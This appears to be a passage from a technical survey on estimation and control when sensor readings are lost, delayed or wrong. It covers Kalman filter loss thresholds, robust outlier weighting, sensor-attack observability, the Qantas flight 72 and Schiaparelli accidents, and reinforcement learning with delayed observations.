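| Predict with the model | 24.9 | 4.2 |
| Hold the last value | 10 | 15.5 |
| Assume zero | 0 | 25.2 |

If the last estimate had been 1 instead of 10, the errors would be 4.2, 4.5 and 4.9, and the choice would hardly matter. With $a = 0.5$, a deviation of 10 would fade to 0.3 in five steps, so zero would be a much better guess than 10. A correct model is more accurate than both guesses in every case, but a slightly wrong model can be misleading. If the true growth factor is 1.25, the state reaches about 30.5 and the prediction is 5.6 too low for that reason alone, while the filter's standard deviation is still 4.2.

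### The critical arrival probability

Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, worked out how often readings must arrive to keep this growth bounded. In their model, each reading arrives independently with probability $\lambda$. They treated a missing reading as one with infinitely large noise, which makes the filter's gain zero, so the filter only predicts. Because the variance depends on which readings happen to arrive, they studied its average. For an unstable process, they proved that the average variance stays bounded if the arrival probability is above a critical value, and otherwise grows without limit from at least some starting points.

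With one variable, the threshold is easy to derive. Censi (2009), in *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations*, gives a short version. A single reading brings the variance down to at most that of the sensor noise, however large it was before. The current variance therefore depends mainly on $j$, the number of readings missed since the last one arrived. A gap of exactly $j$ has probability $\lambda(1-\lambda)^j$, and the variance after a long gap is roughly proportional to $a^{2j}$. The average is then a sum whose terms behave like

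$$\left[a^2(1-\lambda)\right]^j$$

Each extra miss makes the gap less likely by a factor of $1-\lambda$ but multiplies the variance by $a^2$. The sum is finite only if $a^2(1-\lambda)$ is below 1, which means

$$\lambda > 1 - \frac{1}{a^2}$$

To make this rigorous, Censi compares the filter with two simpler ones. Every reading resets the variance to its lowest possible value in one and to its highest in the other. The true variance lies between those of the two simpler filters, which have the same threshold.

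| Growth per step, $a$ | Variance after five missed readings | Critical arrival probability | Loss must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 18 | 0.31 | 69% |
| 1.5 | 103 | 0.56 | 44% |
| 2 | 1,365 | 0.75 | 25% |

In the version of the server room where deviations grow by about 10% a minute, at least 18% of readings must arrive if the sensor sends one a minute, and at least 86% if it sends one every ten minutes.

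A designer should keep the arrival rate well above the threshold. If $a = 1.2$, $Q = 1$ and each reading resets the variance to 1, the average variance is 3.6 when half the readings arrive, 16 when 35% arrive and 156 when 31% arrive.

The filter must also adjust its gain after each gap, because the first reading after a long gap should get more weight. Sinopoli and colleagues compare this filter with one whose gain is constant. For a process with $a = -1.25$, the adjusting filter needs 36% of the readings. By their formula, a constant gain chosen for a channel without losses needs 45%.

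Finally, the thresholds above apply only when the filter can identify which readings are missing. *Bayesian Filtering with Unknown Sensor Measurement Losses* (2018) deals with the harder case of a silent fault, in which the estimator sometimes receives pure noise instead of a measurement and nothing marks the difference.

### What is critical about the threshold?

The threshold is about the average *squared* error, which gives a lot of weight to rare, very long gaps. Censi proves that the average absolute error stays bounded under a weaker condition:

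$$\lambda > 1 - \frac{1}{|a|}$$

For the three processes in the table, this threshold is 0.17, 0.33 and 0.50. With $a = 1.2$ and a quarter of the readings arriving, the average absolute error settles at about 3.2 under the same assumptions as before, while the average squared error is infinite. Censi argues only that neither threshold has a special claim to be called critical, not that absolute error is the better measure. Other ways of averaging the error give different thresholds or no threshold at all.

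The critical threshold also affects the average variance more than it affects individual runs. *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Kar, Sinopoli and Moura, 2009) proves that, under standard conditions on the process and sensors, the variance settles into a fixed probability distribution at any arrival rate above zero. Below the threshold, this distribution may have no finite mean.

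The reason is its long tail, which Mo and Sinopoli (2012), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, show follows a power law. For one variable and independent losses, the chance that the variance exceeds a large value $M$ falls roughly as $M^{-s}$, where

$$s = \frac{\ln\frac{1}{1-\lambda}}{\ln a^2}$$

With $a = 1.2$ and half the readings arriving, $s$ is 1.9, so a variance ten times as large is about 80 times as rare. The mean variance is finite if $s$ is above 1, which is the same condition as before. The distribution changes gradually around that threshold. When arrivals drop from 31% to 30%, the mean becomes infinite, but the chance that the latest five readings are all missing rises only from 15.6% to 16.8%.

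In a simulation with a threshold of 0.36, Sinopoli and colleagues found that the error was about a thousand times smaller at the higher of two arrival rates. Their text gives the rates as 0.3 and 0.4, but the labels on their plots give 0.1 and 0.15, and the labels are probably right. One plot shows errors in the hundreds of thousands, which would take about fifty missed readings in a row. The chance that a given reading is followed by such a gap is less than one in 50 million at an arrival rate of 0.3, but about one in 200 at 0.1. If the labels are right, both runs were below the threshold, so crossing it did not cause the difference between them.

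Shi, Epstein and Murray (2010), in *Kalman Filtering Over a Packet-Dropping Network*, use a different measure, the probability that the variance stays below a chosen bound. This is often more useful. If a robot will hit a wall when its position estimate is off by a metre, errors that large must be rare, whatever the average error is.

### Several variables and irregular sampling

A process with several variables usually has several modes, or patterns of change, each with its own growth factor. *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2010) proves that in most cases the fastest-growing mode alone sets the threshold. If its growth factor is $a_1$, the threshold is $1 - 1/|a_1|^2$, the same as for a single variable. The threshold doesn't depend on the size of the noise, so a more precise sensor reduces the error but can't lower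 the threshold.

This result requires that readings from a single instant be enough to separate any unstable modes that grow at the same rate. If they aren't, the system may tolerate much less loss. *Intermittent Kalman Filtering* (Park and Sahai, 2013) discusses an example with two quantities that double in size at every step, the second also changing sign each time. One sensor measures their sum. Its readings give the sum of the two starting values at even-numbered steps and their difference at odd-numbered steps. The estimator needs a recent reading of each kind to work out both quantities. But readings of one kind come only every second step, and in two steps the variance grows by a factor of 16. The system therefore tolerates a loss of less than 1/16 of its readings, compared with 1/4 for a single quantity that doubles.

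Park and Sahai call this kind of repetition an eigenvalue cycle. A growing oscillation has the same problem if the sensor measures its position exactly four times per cycle, because each reading then repeats the information from two readings earlier with the opposite sign.

The remedy is for the sensor to shift the time of each measurement by a small random amount, so that successive readings no longer fall into two repeating groups. Park and Sahai prove that this almost surely restores the limit set by the fastest mode. For an oscillation that doubles at each step, the tolerable loss rises from 6% to 25%. The change takes little effort, but the estimator must know the actual sampling times, and wrong times can do a lot of harm, as Ingenuity's flight showed. The remedy doesn't help with a process that has a single growing variable, because there is no cycle to break.

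By Mo and Sinopoli's formula, only an exact repetition raises the threshold. A very slight change in the oscillation's frequency can make the threshold jump back to 25%. Over a short gap, however, a near-repetition gives the estimator almost as little new information as an exact one. The actual errors for such a system are therefore worth checking, since the threshold alone can look reassuring.

### Why bursts do more harm

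In the two-state model of bursty loss from the first section, a working channel fails at the next step with probability $p$, and a failed one recovers with probability $q$. The long-run share of lost readings is $p/(p+q)$, and the average outage lasts $1/q$ readings.

Huang and Dey (2007), in *Stability of Kalman filtering with Markovian packet losses*, study the peak variance, which is the variance at the end of each outage. For one variable, they prove that its average stays bounded if and only if

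$$a^2(1-q) < 1$$

The derivation is similar to the one for independent losses. Once an outage has begun, it continues at each step with probability $1-q$, and each further step multiplies the variance by about $a^2$. This condition does not depend on how often outages begin.

Two channels can therefore lose the same share of readings and have very different effects. Both of these lose 10%:

| | Scattered losses | Bursty losses |
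|---|---|---|
| Failure rate $p$ | 0.1 | 0.022 |
| Recovery rate $q$ | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Average outage | 1.1 readings | 5 readings |
| Chance that an outage lasts ten readings or more | 1 in a billion | 13% |
| $a^2(1-q)$ for $a = 1.2$ | 0.14 | 1.15 |

The scattered channel easily meets the condition, but the bursty one fails it. Making outages rarer would not change that, so an engineer would have to shorten them, for instance by switching to a backup channel after a few missed readings. Taken literally, the condition also rules out a channel that fails once a year, if its outages are long enough. This again results from averaging squared errors. In practice, the frequency of outages matters too.

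In Huang and Dey's simulations with $a = 1.4$, the recovery rate must exceed 0.49. In one run of 100 steps at a rate of 0.6, the variance stayed below 50. In another run, at a rate of 0.32, it reached several hundred.

With several variables, the failure rate can matter as well. *Kalman Filtering over Gilbert-Elliott Channels* proves that a curve separates the safe combinations of $p$ and $q$ from the unsafe ones, but the curve's exact position is not known in general. Engineers therefore rely on tests in which a system that passes is guaranteed to be safe, but one that fails may be safe too. These tests can be very cautious. In one two-variable example with a recovery rate of 0.65, Huang and Dey's test allowed a long-run loss of about 6%, while the newer paper's best test passed the same process at every failure rate, which corresponds to losses of up to 61%.

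### Controllers for sporadic measurements

Another approach, as in the previous section, is to design the controller for a longest possible gap between readings. Merco, Ferrante and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Output Feedback Control Design in the Presence of Sporadic Measurements*, assume that readings arrive at least $T_1$ and at most $T_2$ apart, at times not known in advance.

Many such designs hold the last reading until a new one arrives. Merco and colleagues replace the held value with a signal $\hat{y}$ that keeps changing during the gap:

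$$\frac{d\hat{y}}{dt} = H\hat{y} + E\,x_c$$

Here $x_c$ is the controller's internal state. Whenever a reading arrives, $\hat{y}$ jumps to the measured value. Setting both $H$ and $E$ to zero gives the ordinary hold. The method uses matrix inequalities like those in the previous section to choose $H$, $E$ and the controller's settings together. If the inequalities have a solution, deviations die out exponentially when there are no disturbances, and the effect of any disturbances stays within a chosen limit.

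The guarantee holds only while no gap exceeds $T_2$, and on a channel with random losses some gap eventually will. Suppose a sensor sends one reading per second and $T_2$ is five seconds. Five losses in a row then make the gap too long. This happens about once every 31 hours on the scattered channel above, but about every two minutes on the bursty channel, which loses the same 10% of readings.

Different readings can have different limits. *Observer Design for Networked Linear Systems with Fast and Slow Dynamics* (Wang, Maass and colleagues, 2025) derives one maximum interval for channels that carry fast-changing measurements and another for channels that carry slow-changing ones, so a designer can use most of a limited network's capacity for the fast ones.

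Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) combine a random model of measurement loss with limits on the state in *Koopman-Based Robust Model Predictive Control for Nonlinear Systems with Stochastic Intermittent Measurements*. Their controller uses a learned model to find a plan that keeps the process within its limits, with a margin for errors in the estimate. In a long gap, a worst-case margin can grow until no plan satisfies it. They therefore cap the margin at a size that the error exceeds only with a chosen probability, and they let the controller cross the tightened limits at a penalty. The controller then always has a plan, but it can no longer guarantee that the process stays within its limits. Their training method also discourages growing modes in the learned model, which helps the controller tolerate gaps. They tested the controller in a simulation of camera-guided tracking.

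### Readings that vanish when the state is extreme

Liu and colleagues motivate their work with cameras that lose sight of a target behind an obstacle or at the edge of the image, but their two-state model gives the same chance of loss wherever the target is. The thresholds in this section rest on the same assumption, that losses do not depend on the state. Sinopoli and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their conclusion. In their example, a sensor network tracks fleeing players in a pursuit game, and losses depend on the state when the players move near the network's boundary.

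If extreme states cause losses, a missing reading is evidence about the state. Suppose a sensor works only for deviations between −10 and 10 and never fails inside that range. The filter predicts a deviation of 9 with a standard deviation of 2, and no reading arrives. An ordinary Kalman filter keeps its estimate at 9. But the missing reading means the deviation is outside the range, almost certainly above 10, and the best estimate is 11.3. If the channel also loses 10% of readings at random, the missing reading is weaker evidence and the best estimate is 10.7. In both cases, the ordinary filter underestimates the deviation just when the process needs the strongest correction.

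The length of the gap also depends on the state, because readings return only when the process comes back into range. In the models above, a channel recovers with the same probability however large the error is. If $a$ is 1.2 and nothing corrects the deviation, it will probably keep growing and the readings may never return. A low average loss doesn't rule this out, because engineers usually measure it while the process is behaving normally. A controller that replaces missing readings with zero is especially dangerous, since it stops correcting as soon as the deviation leaves the range.

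*Time-Aligned Multichannel Coherence Estimation under Intermittent Observations* (2025) notes that conclusions from incomplete data are sensitive to how observations go missing, and it cites statistical methods that model this pattern along with the data. To use such a method, a controller needs an estimate of the chance of a loss in each state, which is difficult to get for states that nobody has observed. A simpler solution for a sensor with a known range is to send an "above range" message instead of nothing, which gives the controller at least the direction of the deviation.

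## How should a system treat a reading that looks wrong?

A sensor may send an explicit warning such as "above range", but more often a strange value arrives in the normal format, and the software needs a rule for how far to trust it. The rule has to limit trust enough that one faulty sensor can't steer the whole system, but not so much that the software ignores a real change, such as a fire in the server room.

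### How far one reading can move the estimate

A Kalman filter's gain does not depend on the reading, so the correction grows without limit in proportion to the innovation (the reading minus the prediction). With a gain of 0.3, a reading 1 unit from the prediction moves the estimate by 0.3, and a reading 50 units away moves it by 15. Even if the process is steady and all later readings are accurate, each of them removes only 30% of the remaining error, so an error of 15 still takes eight readings to fall below 1.

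Walsh (2024), in *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering*, traces this weakness to the standard filter's assumption that noise follows a bell curve. Only 0.3% of a bell curve lies more than three standard deviations from the mean. If sensor noise really followed that curve, it would almost never produce a reading 50 standard deviations out. The state would more likely have moved, and the filter's large correction would be right. The least-squares derivation leads to the same large correction, because squaring makes one huge misfit outweigh many small ones.

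The examples below use a process with $a = 1$, process noise $Q = 0.09$ and sensor noise $R = 0.7$. The filter settles at a predicted variance of 0.3 and a gain of 0.3, and the innovation normally has a standard deviation of 1.

### Discarding readings beyond a threshold

The obvious remedy is to discard any reading that is too far from the prediction. A common rule accepts a reading only if

$$|y - \hat{x}^-| \le 3\sqrt{P^- + R}$$

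The square root of the innovation's variance is its standard deviation. When a reading fails the test, the filter treats it as missing and keeps its prediction uncorrected, so a reading 50 units off has no effect. If the noise follows a bell curve, the rule also discards 0.3% of good readings. That is a harmless loss of about four a day for a sensor that sends one reading a minute.

A filter that discards surprising readings can fail when those readings are correct. Suppose a duct fails and the server room warms from 24°C to 34°C almost at once. The next reading is 10 degrees from the prediction and the limit is 3, so the filter discards it. It discards the next one too, because the prediction is still 24°C. Each discarded reading raises the variance by 0.09, which widens the limit a little, but the limit does not reach 10 until the filter has discarded 113 readings (ignoring noise). For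 nearly two hours, the controller would act as if the room were on target. This is called the lock-out problem, because the filter rejects the readings that could correct it. If the software compares the innovation with the sensor noise alone, the limit never widens and the lock-out can last indefinitely.

Engineers can reset the filter after, say, five rejected readings in a row, because outliers tend to be isolated while a real change persists. But a stuck sensor's error also persists. Five readings of 34 could mean a hot room or a broken thermometer, and with only one sensor, engineers can't tell which until the controller does something that should change the reading, such as turning up the cooling.

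### Giving surprising readings less weight

A gentler approach lets the influence of a reading fade as it becomes more surprising. Duran-Martin, Altamirano and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes*, do this with a small change to the Kalman filter. Bayes' rule combines the prediction with the likelihood of the reading, which says how probable the reading would be in each possible state. Generalised Bayes allows some other measure of fit in place of the likelihood. Here it is the likelihood raised to the power $W^2$, where for one variable

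$$W = \left(1 + \frac{(y-\hat{x}^-)^2}{c^2}\right)^{-1/2}$$

$W$ is close to 1 for a reading near the prediction and approaches 0 for a distant one. The constant $c$ sets how soon the weight drops. In the filter's equations, the only effect is to replace the sensor variance $R$ with $R/W^2$, so a surprising reading counts as a noisy one. The gain becomes

$$K = \frac{W^2P^-}{W^2P^- + R}$$

For the example process with $c = 3$, the three rules compare as follows.

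| Distance of reading from prediction | Shift, ordinary filter | Shift, threshold of 3 | Shift, weighted filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 50 | 15 | 0 | 0.08 |

No single reading can shift the weighted estimate by more than 0.54, and the most influential reading is only 3.6 units off.

Duran-Martin and colleagues prove the general version. They measure a false reading's influence by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the filter's results with the false reading and with the true one. This divergence grows without limit for the ordinary filter as the false reading moves farther away, but stays bounded for the weighted filter if $W$ and $W^2|y|$ are both bounded. A distant reading shifts the weighted filter's estimate by the distance times the gain, which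 is roughly $W^2P^-/R$. Since $W^2$ falls as the inverse square of the distance, the shift shrinks to zero as the distance grows.

Discarding readings beyond a threshold also satisfies this theorem, with a $W$ that jumps from 1 to 0, but it recovers more slowly from a real change than weighting does. When the server room's temperature jumps by 10 degrees, the ordinary filter comes within one degree of the truth after 7 readings, the weighted filter after 13, and the threshold filter only after it has discarded 113. The weighted filter's weight never reaches zero, so every reading pulls the estimate a little closer. And because a reading with a low weight adds little information, the variance rises and later readings get a larger gain.

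The theorem covers only a single false reading among true ones. A broken thermometer that keeps sending 34 would shift the weighted filter in 13 steps, just as a real change would.

Duran-Martin and colleagues tested two forms of their filter, one with the smooth weight and one with a threshold. In the first test, the filters had to track an object moving in a plane over 500 runs of 1,000 steps. When 5% of the readings were centred on twice the true position, both forms followed the object, but the ordinary filter and one of two established robust filters did not. The new filters took about as long to run as the ordinary one, while the established ones took 1.2 to 5.3 times as long because they repeat their calculation several times for each reading. The threshold form had much larger errors in some runs than in the rest. Lock-out would produce that pattern, since this form compares the innovation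 with sensor noise alone, but there may be another cause.

The second test used the filters to train small neural networks on data in which a random number between −50 and 50 had replaced one target value in ten. Only the two new filters were both faster and more accurate than gradient descent, the usual training method. The third test used a simplified 100-variable model of the atmosphere, where about one time step in ten contained a reading of exactly 100. Weighted filters did well over a wider range of thresholds than a competing method that clips extreme values before using them.

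In the tracking test, the researchers tuned each filter by minimising its error on the first run, which requires knowing the true state. An engineer can do that in simulation, but simulated outliers may not resemble real ones. The method also assumes $Q$ and $R$ are known, and its inventors say it does not handle abrupt jumps in the state itself.

Walsh arrives at a similar filter from a different direction, by changing the noise model. Each reading still has bell-curve noise, but the variance of that noise is itself random and occasionally very large. Averaged over the possible variances, the noise has heavy tails, so a distant reading no longer forces the conclusion that the state has moved. With a suitable distribution for the variance (an inverse gamma), the total noise follows Student's $t$ distribution. The standard weight for a reading under such noise is

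$$\frac{\nu + 1}{\nu + e^2/R}$$

where $e$ is the misfit and a smaller $\nu$ means heavier tails. This also falls with the square of the misfit, so the two approaches treat extreme readings in much the same way. In Walsh's simulations, this filter and three other robust ones all beat the ordinary filter when there were outliers, and Walsh's gave the most consistent results. It too makes no allowance for sudden jumps in the state.

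### What extra sensors can settle

A second sensor helps answer the question that no filter could. If two thermometers read 24 and 34, at least one is wrong, but the readings don't show which. If a third reads 24.2, the software can use the median of the three, 24.2, instead of the average, 27.4. If two of the sensors are accurate, the median always falls within the range of their readings, whatever the third reads.

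Voting of this kind needs sensors that measure the same quantity. Many systems instead have sensors for related quantities, such as position and speed, and a model that connects them. Shoukry and Tabuada work out how many corrupted sensors such a system can tolerate in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013). They assume that an adversary controls up to $s$ of the $p$ sensors and can make them report anything at any time, but cannot switch to other sensors later. They also assume that the other sensors have no noise and that the model is exact.

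A system is observable if a series of readings, together with the known commands, determines its state uniquely. Shoukry and Tabuada call a system $s$-sparse observable if it remains observable after any $s$ sensors are removed. They prove that the software can recover the exact state when $s$ sensors are corrupted if and only if the system is $2s$-sparse observable.

To see why the number doubles, suppose two different states $x$ and $x'$ could both explain the same data, each with its own set of at most $s$ false sensors. Write $\mathcal{O}x$ for the readings that honest sensors would give in state $x$, and $E$ for what the adversary adds. Then

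$$\mathcal{O}x + E = \mathcal{O}x' + E' \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathcal{O}(x - x') = E' - E$$

The right-hand side is zero except at sensors in the two sets, which together contain at most $2s$ sensors. All the other sensors would give identical readings in both states, so they could not distinguish $x$ from $x'$. But if the system is $2s$-sparse observable, the sensors left after removing any $2s$ can distinguish any two states, so only one state can fit the data.

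The other half of the proof constructs an attack. Suppose that removing some set of $2s$ sensors leaves $x$ and $x'$ indistinguishable. The adversary divides those sensors into two groups of $s$. If the true state is $x$, the adversary makes the first group report what it would report in $x'$. If the true state is $x'$, the adversary makes the second group report what it would report in $x$. Either way, the first group's readings fit $x'$, the second group's fit $x$, and all the others fit both. The data are identical, so no algorithm can determine which state is the true one.

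Therefore, no system can withstand an adversary who controls half its sensors, because removing twice that number leaves none. Detecting a fault is easier than correcting it. If the second explanation is that every sensor is uncorrupted, $E'$ is zero and only $s$ sensors may be corrupted. Detection therefore requires the system to stay observable after losing any $s$ sensors. For example, two thermometers are enough to detect a fault in one of them, but correcting it takes three.

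Having fewer than half the sensors corrupted is not always enough, however. Suppose a robot has two position sensors and one speed sensor, and an adversary adds five metres to one of the position readings. The two positions now disagree, but the speed reading is consistent with both because a constant offset does not affect speed. In the theorem's terms, removing both position sensors leaves only speed, which is not enough to determine where the robot is. A third position sensor would solve the problem. If the offset drifted instead of staying at five metres, comparing the positions with the speed reading would reveal the false one.

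Checking the condition can take a lot of work because it covers every possible set of $2s$ sensors. With 20 sensors, of which 5 may give false readings, there are 184,756 sets of 10 to check. In practice, uncompromised sensors are also noisy, so an adversary can introduce a small error and hide it within the noise.

### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth as Qantas flight 72 suddenly pitched nose-down while cruising level. Two of its three air data units worked normally throughout. According to Shoukry and Tabuada, three sensors are enough to correct for one that fails. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's accident report, *In-flight upset* (2011), explains why the software still followed the faulty unit.

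The quantity that mattered was the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it gets too large, the wing stalls, so the flight control computers respond to a high value by pushing the nose down. For most quantities they used the median of the three units. They could not safely do so here, because sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage and sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways through the air, the two right-hand sensors can be wrong together and outvote the correct one. The computers therefore followed a special procedure:

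1. They compared the three values 25 times a second. If one stayed too far from the median for more than a second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight.
2. To control the aircraft, they used the average of sensors 1 and 2 and limited how fast the result could change.
3. If sensor 1 or 2 strayed too far from the median, they held the last good result for 1.2 seconds.
4. When the hold ended, they took the current average of sensors 1 and 2 for one sample, with no rate limit and no comparison with the median.

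Airbus had added the hold after a test flight in December 1991, when both right-hand sensors were temporarily wrong and the earlier software rejected the correct one on the left. The engineers judged that the aircraft could use an old value for at most 1.2 seconds while manoeuvring. Using it for longer would itself be dangerous, so the software then had to take a new one.

At 04:40:26 UTC, unit 1 began to send brief false values (spikes) for many quantities. Its processor had probably attached the label of one quantity to the value of another. The fault was silent because the unit marked its air data as valid. About two minutes later, a spike in the angle of attack triggered the hold, which kept the angle at the correct value of 2.3 degrees. When the hold ended 1.2 seconds later, a second spike, of 50.6 degrees, was present. The fourth step averaged it with the correct 2.3 degrees from unit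 2 and passed on 26 degrees.

According to Airbus simulations matched to the recorded movements, the second spike lasted at least 0.4 seconds but less than the full second that would have led to rejection. The rate limit, which normally protects against spikes, then prolonged the error by letting the false value fall only gradually after the spike had ended. Two protective functions responded at once and moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, 10 degrees nose-down. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' controls had no effect on the pitch.

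The aircraft lost 690 feet (210 metres), and almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes after the first, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

A plain median would have ignored every spike on this flight, but it would have been vulnerable to the sideslip problem. A simple range check in the unit would not have helped either, because the false angles were within the permitted range. A larger error would have done less harm, because the software would have switched off one of the two protective functions if the result had exceeded 30 degrees.

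Each flight control computer also had two channels that checked each other's calculations, with software written by different teams. But both teams worked from the same specification, so both channels accepted the second spike. The channels disagreed only because they sampled the data at slightly different moments, and that disagreement shut out the first computer only after the nose had started to go down.

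Airbus's safety assessment covered a single unit giving a steadily wrong value or a spike, and two units failing together. It did not cover repeated spikes from one unit at the interval that led to this event. The ATSB found no other such event in 28 million flight hours, which put the risk within the certification limits. That rate is reassuring for a random fault, but an adversary who knew about the 1.2-second hold could have produced the same pattern every time.

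The ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm* describes the redesigned software, which still averages sensors 1 and 2 but no longer has the 1.2-second hold. It checks the three values against each other more thoroughly. It also monitors each one for oscillation over time and, if a unit behaves erratically, rejects it for the rest of the flight. The old software assessed each spike separately and rejected a unit only for a long continuous deviation, so it could keep using a sensor that failed repeatedly. While Airbus prepared the new software, it told crews to switch off a unit that showed signs of the fault. When the same fault occurred on another Qantas A330 that December, the crew switched off the unit's air data within 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not pitch down.

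### The Schiaparelli lander

The flight 72 software needed a way to resume using a sensor after rejecting its readings, but it resumed too soon. Schiaparelli, a European Space Agency (ESA) test lander, had a similar rule with a longer time limit. It crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016 because its software rejected the wrong sensor's readings.

The lander had one inertial unit to measure its rotation and a radar to measure its distance from the ground. *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) summarises the official inquiry, which found that the parachute made the lander swing about 2.5 times a second when it opened. This was faster than the inertial unit could measure, so the unit sent its maximum value and a flag indicating that it had saturated.

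That flag made the fault explicit, but the software handled it badly. While the flag was up, the software treated the lander as rotating steadily at the maximum rate. The engineers expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds. It lasted about a second, according to an ESA statement quoted in Lakdawalla (2016). In a second of swinging at that frequency, the real rotation would have reversed about five times and largely cancelled out. The software instead added up the rotation in one direction, so its estimate of the lander's orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees, almost upside down. At the same rate, 15 milliseconds would have caused an error of only two or three degrees, and the inquiry concluded that the landing would then probably have succeeded.

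The error did nothing visible until the radar came on almost a minute later. The radar measures distance along the lander's axis, so the software calculates altitude as

$$\text{altitude} = \text{distance} \times \cos(\text{tilt})$$

The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a correct distance of 4 kilometres would become an altitude of about −3.9 kilometres, which is below the ground. The software did not check whether the altitude was plausible.

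The lander's software did check whether the radar agreed with the inertial estimate, and the two disagreed for more than five seconds. But the designers had planned only for a faulty radar. They had also reasoned that the lander could not land without radar, so after five seconds the software used the radar data anyway. It combined the correct radar distance with a tilt angle that was wrong and that it had not checked for error.

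The negative altitude made the lander appear low enough for the software to release the parachute and fire the thrusters. The software was supposed to shut the thrusters down when the lander's combined energy from height and motion was small, and the large negative altitude made that sum negative at once. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* gives the planned burn as 30 seconds, but the thrusters ran for only 3. Schiaparelli then fell from 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at about 540 kilometres per hour.

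Unlike the Airbus, the lander had no second and third unit to outvote the faulty one, but its software could have checked the readings against physical facts. Altitude cannot be negative during a descent, and it cannot drop from 3.7 kilometres to below zero in a second. A lander that receives radar echoes from the ground cannot be pointing its radar at the sky. Tolker-Nielsen recommends checks of this sort on altitude, tilt and acceleration. Any of them could have shown that the tilt estimate was wrong, but the software would also have needed another way to land. The inquiry therefore called for backup modes, and suggested that the radar alone could have determined which way was down and guided the lander to a soft landing.

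## Can an agent be trained to act on late, missing or false observations?

The designers of the Airbus and Schiaparelli software decided in advance how it should respond to each fault they expected, but both accidents involved faults they had not expected. An agent trained by reinforcement learning can instead practise on faulty observations and find its own responses by trial and error. Theorists have proved that this works for late and missing observations with a reasonable amount of practice. But practice cannot replace information that has not arrived, and it helps less reliably against false observations.

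### Adding past actions to the state

Suppose that every observation arrives $\Delta$ steps late, so at time $t$ the agent receives the state $s_{t-\Delta}$. The usual remedy is to enlarge what counts as the state. An augmented state consists of the last observed state and all the actions since then:

$$x_t = (s_{t-\Delta},\ a_{t-\Delta},\ \ldots,\ a_{t-1})$$

The predictor that stabilised the server room used the same information: an old reading and a record of later commands. Under the Markov assumption, states before that reading add no information about the present, so $x_t$ contains everything the agent can know about it. Usually $x_t$ determines only a probability for each possible current state, and these probabilities are the agent's belief.

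The augmented states form an ordinary Markov decision process. At each step:

1. The agent chooses an action $a_t$ based on $x_t$.
2. The next observation, $s_{t-\Delta+1}$, arrives. Its probabilities depend only on $s_{t-\Delta}$ and $a_{t-\Delta}$, which are both in $x_t$.
3. The agent removes the oldest action from its list and adds the newest.

The reward for a step is the average reward over the belief. Standard learning algorithms work on this process unchanged, and its best policy is also best for the delayed problem.

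The difficulty is the number of augmented states, which is $S \times A^\Delta$ for $S$ states, $A$ actions and a delay of $\Delta$ steps. With 10 states and 4 actions, a delay of 5 steps gives $10 \times 4^5 = 10{,}240$ augmented states, and a delay of 10 steps gives more than 10 million. An agent that learns about each augmented state separately has to visit every one many times.

Alves Neto describes using a recurrent neural network instead, which updates an internal memory with each new observation and action, so the designer doesn't have to choose how many past actions to include. However, training on long sequences needs more memory and computation, and it is harder to work out which of many earlier actions led to a reward.

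### How much practice an agent needs

Theorists measure the cost of learning as regret, the total reward that an agent misses because it has not yet found the best policy. Over $K$ episodes of practice,

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V^*_k - V_k\right)$$

where $V_k$ is the expected total reward of the policy that the agent uses in episode $k$, and $V^*_k$ is that of the best policy. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability*, compare the agent with the best policy that receives the same late or incomplete observations. Regret defined this way measures only what more practice could fix.

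If observations are instant and each episode has $H$ steps, the best algorithms have a regret of about $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$. The average per episode falls as $1/\sqrt{K}$, so four times as much practice halves it. For delayed observations, Chen and colleagues prove that regret is at most about

$$D^{5/2}\sqrt{H^3SAK}$$

where $D$ is the longest delay plus one. (If $D$ is larger than $H$, then $H$ takes its place, because an observation that arrives after the episode is useless for acting in it.) The delay itself may be random, as long as observations arrive in order and at most one new one arrives per step.

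The bound grows as a power of the delay, not exponentially, because every change from one augmented state to another depends only on a single step of the original process and the chance that an observation arrives. In the example with 10,240 augmented states, the agent therefore needs to learn the outcome probabilities for 40 state-action pairs instead of 40,960. After each episode, when the late observations have arrived, the algorithm counts how often each action in each state led to each next state. It raises the estimated value of rarely tried actions to encourage exploration, then computes a new policy.

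The next table compares this bound with the bound for an algorithm that treats the augmented states as unrelated. It shows how many times larger each bound is with delay than without, for four actions and ignoring constants.

| Delay | Augmented states treated as unrelated | Chen and colleagues' bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 32 | 88 |
| 10 steps | 1,024 | 401 |
| 20 steps | about 1 million | 2,021 |

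The new bound is better only for delays of eight steps or more. This may reflect the proof more than the algorithm, since actual regret can be far below a bound. The paper also proves that for any algorithm there are problems in which regret grows at least as $\sqrt{D}$, so the true effect of delay lies between $\sqrt{D}$ and $D^{5/2}$.

These results concern how much practice an agent needs, not how much computation. Finding the best policy is NP-hard in general, even with a perfect model and a fixed delay, so computing time probably grows exponentially with the delay in the worst case.

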